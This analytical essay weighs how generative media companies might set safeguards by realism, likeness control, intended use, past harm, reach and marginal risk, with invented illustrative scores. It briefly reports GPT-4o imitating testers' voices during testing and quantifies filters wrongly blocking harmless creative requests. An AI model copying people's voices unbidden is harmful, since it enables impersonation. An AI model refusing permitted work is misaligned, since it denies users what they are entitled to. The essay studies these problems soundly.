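A company can measure the realism of a new model's output before release by testing how often it fools viewers, which gives early warning of deception. Safeguards based on realism also cover fakes that depict nobody in particular, such as footage of an explosion that never happened, which a rule about likeness would miss. Some written rules already refer to realism, such as Adobe's definition of graphic gore, which includes "an element of realism" whether or not the scene is fictional.

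The main objection to basing safeguards on realism is that crude images also do serious harm. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) cites a Telegram bot that people had used by 2020 to make more than 100,000 sexualised images of women with rudimentary techniques. A realism threshold would probably have exempted it. Supporters of a threshold can reply that realism still matters for deception, so the example only rules it out as the sole trigger for stricter safeguards. Even for deception, though, realism stops distinguishing between models once viewers can no longer spot the fakes.

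A rule could target deception directly. YouTube's *Violent or graphic content policies* prohibit staged versions of banned footage if viewers don't get enough context to know it is staged. A video site can apply this rule because it has the video's title and description. The company that runs a generator doesn't know what caption someone will add later, so it has to judge the file alone.

### Control over a person's likeness

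Making a sexual image of a particular colleague, or a fraudulent call in a particular daughter's voice, requires some way to reproduce that person. An inspector can also check whether a product accepts a face or a voice on the first day, without recruiting viewers.

The usual safeguard for likeness is to require consent, which can give the person depicted a veto. A minister could stop a cartoonist from showing him asleep during his own budget speech. Runway's *Usage Policy* (2026) prohibits using an image, video or recording of another person without their permission. Read literally, that would prohibit a cartoon made from the minister's photograph and a news programme's reconstruction of something he did in public.

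A narrower rule could require consent for any depiction of a private person, and for sexual or deceptive depictions of anyone. Companies would then have to decide who counts as a public figure, which OpenAI said it didn't want to do. They would make mistakes about local councillors and people who are briefly famous. Those mistakes seem acceptable, because a cartoonist who is wrongly refused can still draw the councillor by hand, while a private woman has no way to undo the harm once her colleagues have seen a sexual image of her.

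### Intended use

Runway bars live characters intended to give medical, legal or financial advice, or to engage people under 18. The same technology can animate a false doctor or a museum guide, so intended use would distinguish them where realism and likeness would not. Intended use also identifies an app sold for undressing people in photographs, even if its images are poor.

But people can lie about their purposes, and a man who wants a sexual picture of his colleague won't say so. Courts partly solve this problem for drug sellers by looking at prices and marketing. A service rarely has such evidence about a single request, so intended use is better for classifying products than for screening users. Intended use can also justify looser controls. If a hospital vouches for a patient who wants a copy of her own voice, an impostor would have to fool both the hospital and the software.

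### Harm already done

A record of abuse is firmer evidence than a prediction. Google DeepMind considers "the historical incidence and severity of related events" before release, according to a passage quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). One objection is that a rule based on past abuse has no effect until someone has been hurt, and a new kind of product has no record.

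The word "related" is part of the answer, because a company can learn from harm done with other companies' products. After the Grok episode, every company with a photo editor had evidence of what people might do with its own. Past harm should therefore be enough to justify tighter controls, though a lack of complaints is no reason to loosen them.

### Reach

If two services fail equally often and receive the same share of abusive requests, the one with 1,000 times as many requests will produce 1,000 times as many forbidden images. For this reason, Google DeepMind also considers the scope of a release. Ease of posting matters too, as it did when Grok's account edited a photograph and published the result in one step.

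However, a limit that varied with size could backfire. Suppose the large service had to fail 1,000 times less often than a small one, so that both produced the same number of forbidden images. If its users then moved to 1,000 small services, each could meet its looser limit while the total rose 1,000-fold. It would be better to set the same maximum failure rate for everyone and scale other duties with reach, such as how many human reviewers a company employs. Ease of posting is a better trigger for stricter safeguards than the number of users, because a company can change it directly, for instance by separating the edit and publish buttons.

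### The marginal-risk argument

All five triggers concern the product itself. Another approach judges a release by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds to what people can already do with existing tools. Kapoor and colleagues developed a six-step version for open-weight models, but the reasoning applies to hosted ones too:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Establish how much of this risk exists without the new models.
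3. Identify the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence of the risk that the new models add.
5. Consider how easily people could build new defences or adapt old ones.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They used these steps to assess seven studies of misuse, including one on voice-cloning scams and one on non-consensual intimate imagery, and found six of the analyses incomplete. Those six weren't enough on their own to show an added risk, though that didn't make them wrong.

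Kapoor and colleagues' own analysis of intimate imagery shows why the argument doesn't always favour release. They found that generators add a great deal, even though people had long used Photoshop to make such pictures. Someone can train an open-weight model to make sexual images of a specific person, and a novice can then use that version far more easily than Photoshop, often on a phone or laptop. A proper comparison has to include the skill and time each tool requires, as well as whether it can produce the picture at all.

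The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) accepts that considering marginal risk helps keep controls proportionate, but argues that companies or regulators must first decide how much total risk is tolerable. Otherwise, risk could build up to an unacceptable level even if each developer adds only a little, as can happen across a chain of medical devices.

More recently, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) has defended the comparison, arguing that a model adds minimal risk if it only replicates abilities that are already cheap and accessible. It reserves the most intensive evaluation for open models that surpass the best closed ones. But it warns that a comparison made at release doesn't settle how much harm follows, partly because further training can weaken a model's protections. A video model might add no risk at release but become much more dangerous a month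 later, when someone shares a version trained on a private woman's face.

### When every company points to the others

Google DeepMind's framework states that if similarly capable models have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our release is likely low". Suppose three companies sell equally good photo editors with equally weak filters. If one company tightened its filter, it would achieve little, because abusers would switch to the other two editors. If all three did, abusers would have no equivalent editor to switch to. Marginal risk may therefore help one company judge the effect of its own decision, but it gives a regulator no reason to leave the whole market alone.

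Customers can already switch between models easily. For November 2026 alone, Runway's *Product Updates & Changelog* lists new models from ByteDance, Google, Ideogram, Kling, MiniMax and OpenAI, all available through Runway. A customer whose request fails with one model can try another without opening a new account. But a company that sells access to many models could also apply the same checks to all of them.

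Competition may also make companies less careful than this reasoning assumes. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) links unsafe choices to a rival's behaviour and to falling behind. The finding is tentative because it came from exploratory analysis of a short, simplified game. The game also focused on risk to the players. When a photo editor's safeguards fail, most of the harm falls on the people depicted, which gives a company that is behind even less reason to be careful.

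Kapoor and colleagues' framework allows comparisons with hypothetical baselines, so a regulator could compare each photo editor with a market in which every equivalent product has a working consent check. A company could then no longer excuse its weak safeguards by citing a rival's. The regulator would still have to weigh the added harm against the benefits of release, which Kapoor and colleagues say their framework doesn't do.

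### What too much control costs

Even an accurate filter can block more harmless requests than harmful ones. Ghadiyaram (2024) reported in *Foundations for Safe Generative Media* that Runway's visual filter caught 88% of prohibited material and wrongly flagged 2.8% of acceptable material. If one request in 100 broke the rules, then out of 10,000 requests the filter would block 88 of the 100 harmful ones and about 277 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so roughly three-quarters of the blocked requests would be harmless.

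Many of these refusals are minor. A user complained on Google's developer forum that Omni refused to tint a video green (*Omni video editing instantly rejects harmless prompts in Flow and Gemini app*). One complaint doesn't show how common the problem is, and the user could probably tint the clip with other software.

Other refusals do more harm. A satirist who has to wait two days for an appeal may find that the joke is out of date. A documentary maker might want to protect a frightened witness by replacing her face with a generated one, which requires the same editing ability that a likeness rule restricts. A horror director needs wounds to look real, so a rule based on realism would become stricter just as the tool became good enough to use.

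The hardest case is in voice cloning. Asking users to read a sentence aloud is one of the better checks against voice theft, but a patient who has already lost her speech can't do it. She may have hours of old family videos and a good reason to clone her voice from them. The software can't distinguish her from someone who has collected recordings of a stranger. A clinician could confirm her identity and consent, but the company would need staff to handle such requests. Otherwise the check excludes some of the people who would benefit most, and neither recall nor the unsafe-output rate would show this.

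### Runway's rules and its filters

In November 2026, Runway tried to bring its written rules closer to what its moderation allowed. Its March policy banned "graphic violence" and gore such as dismemberment, but didn't say whether an ordinary sword fight was acceptable. According to gen-ai.news' *Closing the Gap Between Policy and Practice* (2026), Runway now explicitly allows sword fights, gunfights and horror scenes if they stop short of content designed to cause real harm. The site interprets the change as a response to film-makers who found the moderation inconsistent or too restrictive. The bans on sexualising minors and on non-consensual scenarios stayed the same.

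It is unclear whether Runway also changed its filters. If they already allowed sword fights, the update only brought the written rules into line with them. But if film-makers were complaining about blocked scenes, the filters had sometimes been stricter than the March text required. Either way, a director who read the rules couldn't have predicted what Runway would generate, and a researcher who compared companies by their written policies could have misjudged how strict Runway was.

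Wrongful blocks could also contribute to an account's suspension. Runway suspends accounts when its moderation blocks too many of their requests, according to its developer page *Content Moderation System*, which doesn't specify a limit. At the 2024 error rate, a director who made 500 acceptable requests would have about 14 blocked. The page suggests that developers add their own moderation first, which could protect the account but would add another filter that might block harmless scenes. Runway lets users appeal suspensions, and the November update added a way to report wrongful blocks and harmful material that the filters missed.

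Runway also says that its safety systems must grow as its models become more capable. It can do this and still allow more fictional violence if better filters can distinguish a staged fight from gore. Allowing more fictional violence would be hard to justify under a rule based only on realism, since staged gunfights look more real with each model. A rule based on harm to real people could allow the gunfight and still restrict a harmful picture of someone's colleague, even if the picture looked much less realistic.

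### An illustration with four products

The following scores are invented to illustrate two rules. The first rule is based only on realism. The score is 0 if viewers can easily tell the output is generated, 1 if some of them mistake it for real and 2 if they can hardly tell it from the real thing. A score of 0 leads to basic safeguards, 1 to middle safeguards and 2 to the strictest.

The second rule gives 0 to 2 points each for control over a real person's likeness, the severity of the likely harm, and how hard that harm is to undo (irreversibility). The total is control × (severity + irreversibility). A total of 0 to 2 leads to basic safeguards, 3 to 5 to middle ones, and 6 to 8 to the strictest. Control multiplies the other scores because a product that can't reproduce a chosen person can't be used to abuse that person's likeness. If the rule added all three scores, as the medical software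 matrix adds its two factors, such a product could still reach the middle level.

| Product | Realism | Control | Severity | Irreversibility | Realism-only rule | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stylised images from text, with real names blocked | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Basic | 0: basic |
| Editing of real faces | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Strictest | 8: strictest |
| Voice cloning from any recording | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | Middle | 6: strictest |
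| Live avatars from one photo, with preset voices | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Strictest | 3: middle |

The rules give different results for the last two products. The voice cloner gets 1 for realism because listeners in the study by Barrington and colleagues identified most of the clones as fake, but a fraudster only needs the voice to match a particular person's. It gets 1 for irreversibility because a bank can sometimes recover stolen money.

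The live avatar resembles Runway Characters, which, according to Runway's *Research Papers*, turns a single picture of anything from a photorealistic person to a cartoon mascot into a talking character. The version scored here uses only preset voices, so it can copy a person's face but not their voice. A mother would probably notice that her daughter's face was speaking in a stranger's voice. If the company let users add a voice sample, the control score would rise to 2 and the total to 6, which would require the strictest safeguards. Similarly, if the stylised generator began to accept photographs, its total would rise from 0 to 6. Neither change would affect realism, so the realism-only rule would require no new safeguards.

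The next table applies the two rules to failures that have already happened.

| Failure | Realism-only rule | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|
| Telegram bot that sexualised photographs of women | Basic | Strictest |
| Explicit images from the first open-weight Stable Diffusion | Basic or middle | Strictest |
| Grok's edits of women's photographs | Middle, or strictest if the edits passed as photographs | Strictest |
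| Instant voice clones with only a tick-box for consent | Middle | Strictest |
| GPT-4o imitating users' voices during testing | Middle | Basic |

The combined rule does better on the first four. Stable Diffusion scores 2 for control, although it took written prompts, because people who downloaded it could train it on a particular person's face. The rule fails on GPT-4o, which offered only preset voices and so would have scored 0 for control before testers heard it copy their own voices. A regulator would have to score a model's behavior in attack tests as well as its advertised features.

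Even the strictest safeguards wouldn't have prevented every case. The people behind the Telegram bot would presumably have ignored either rule, so Telegram would have had to remove the bot. Neither rule measures how easily users can post the output, which made Grok's edits much more damaging. The combined rule also gives a score of 0 to a model that makes flawless footage of an imaginary explosion, because no real person appears in it. Realism would have to remain a separate trigger for stricter safeguards when the events are invented.

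The results also depend on who does the scoring. The voice cloner is exactly at the cutoff, so taking one point off either its severity or its irreversibility would lower its total to 4 and move it to the middle level. A company scoring its own product would have an incentive to remove that point, perhaps by arguing that banks usually refund the victims.
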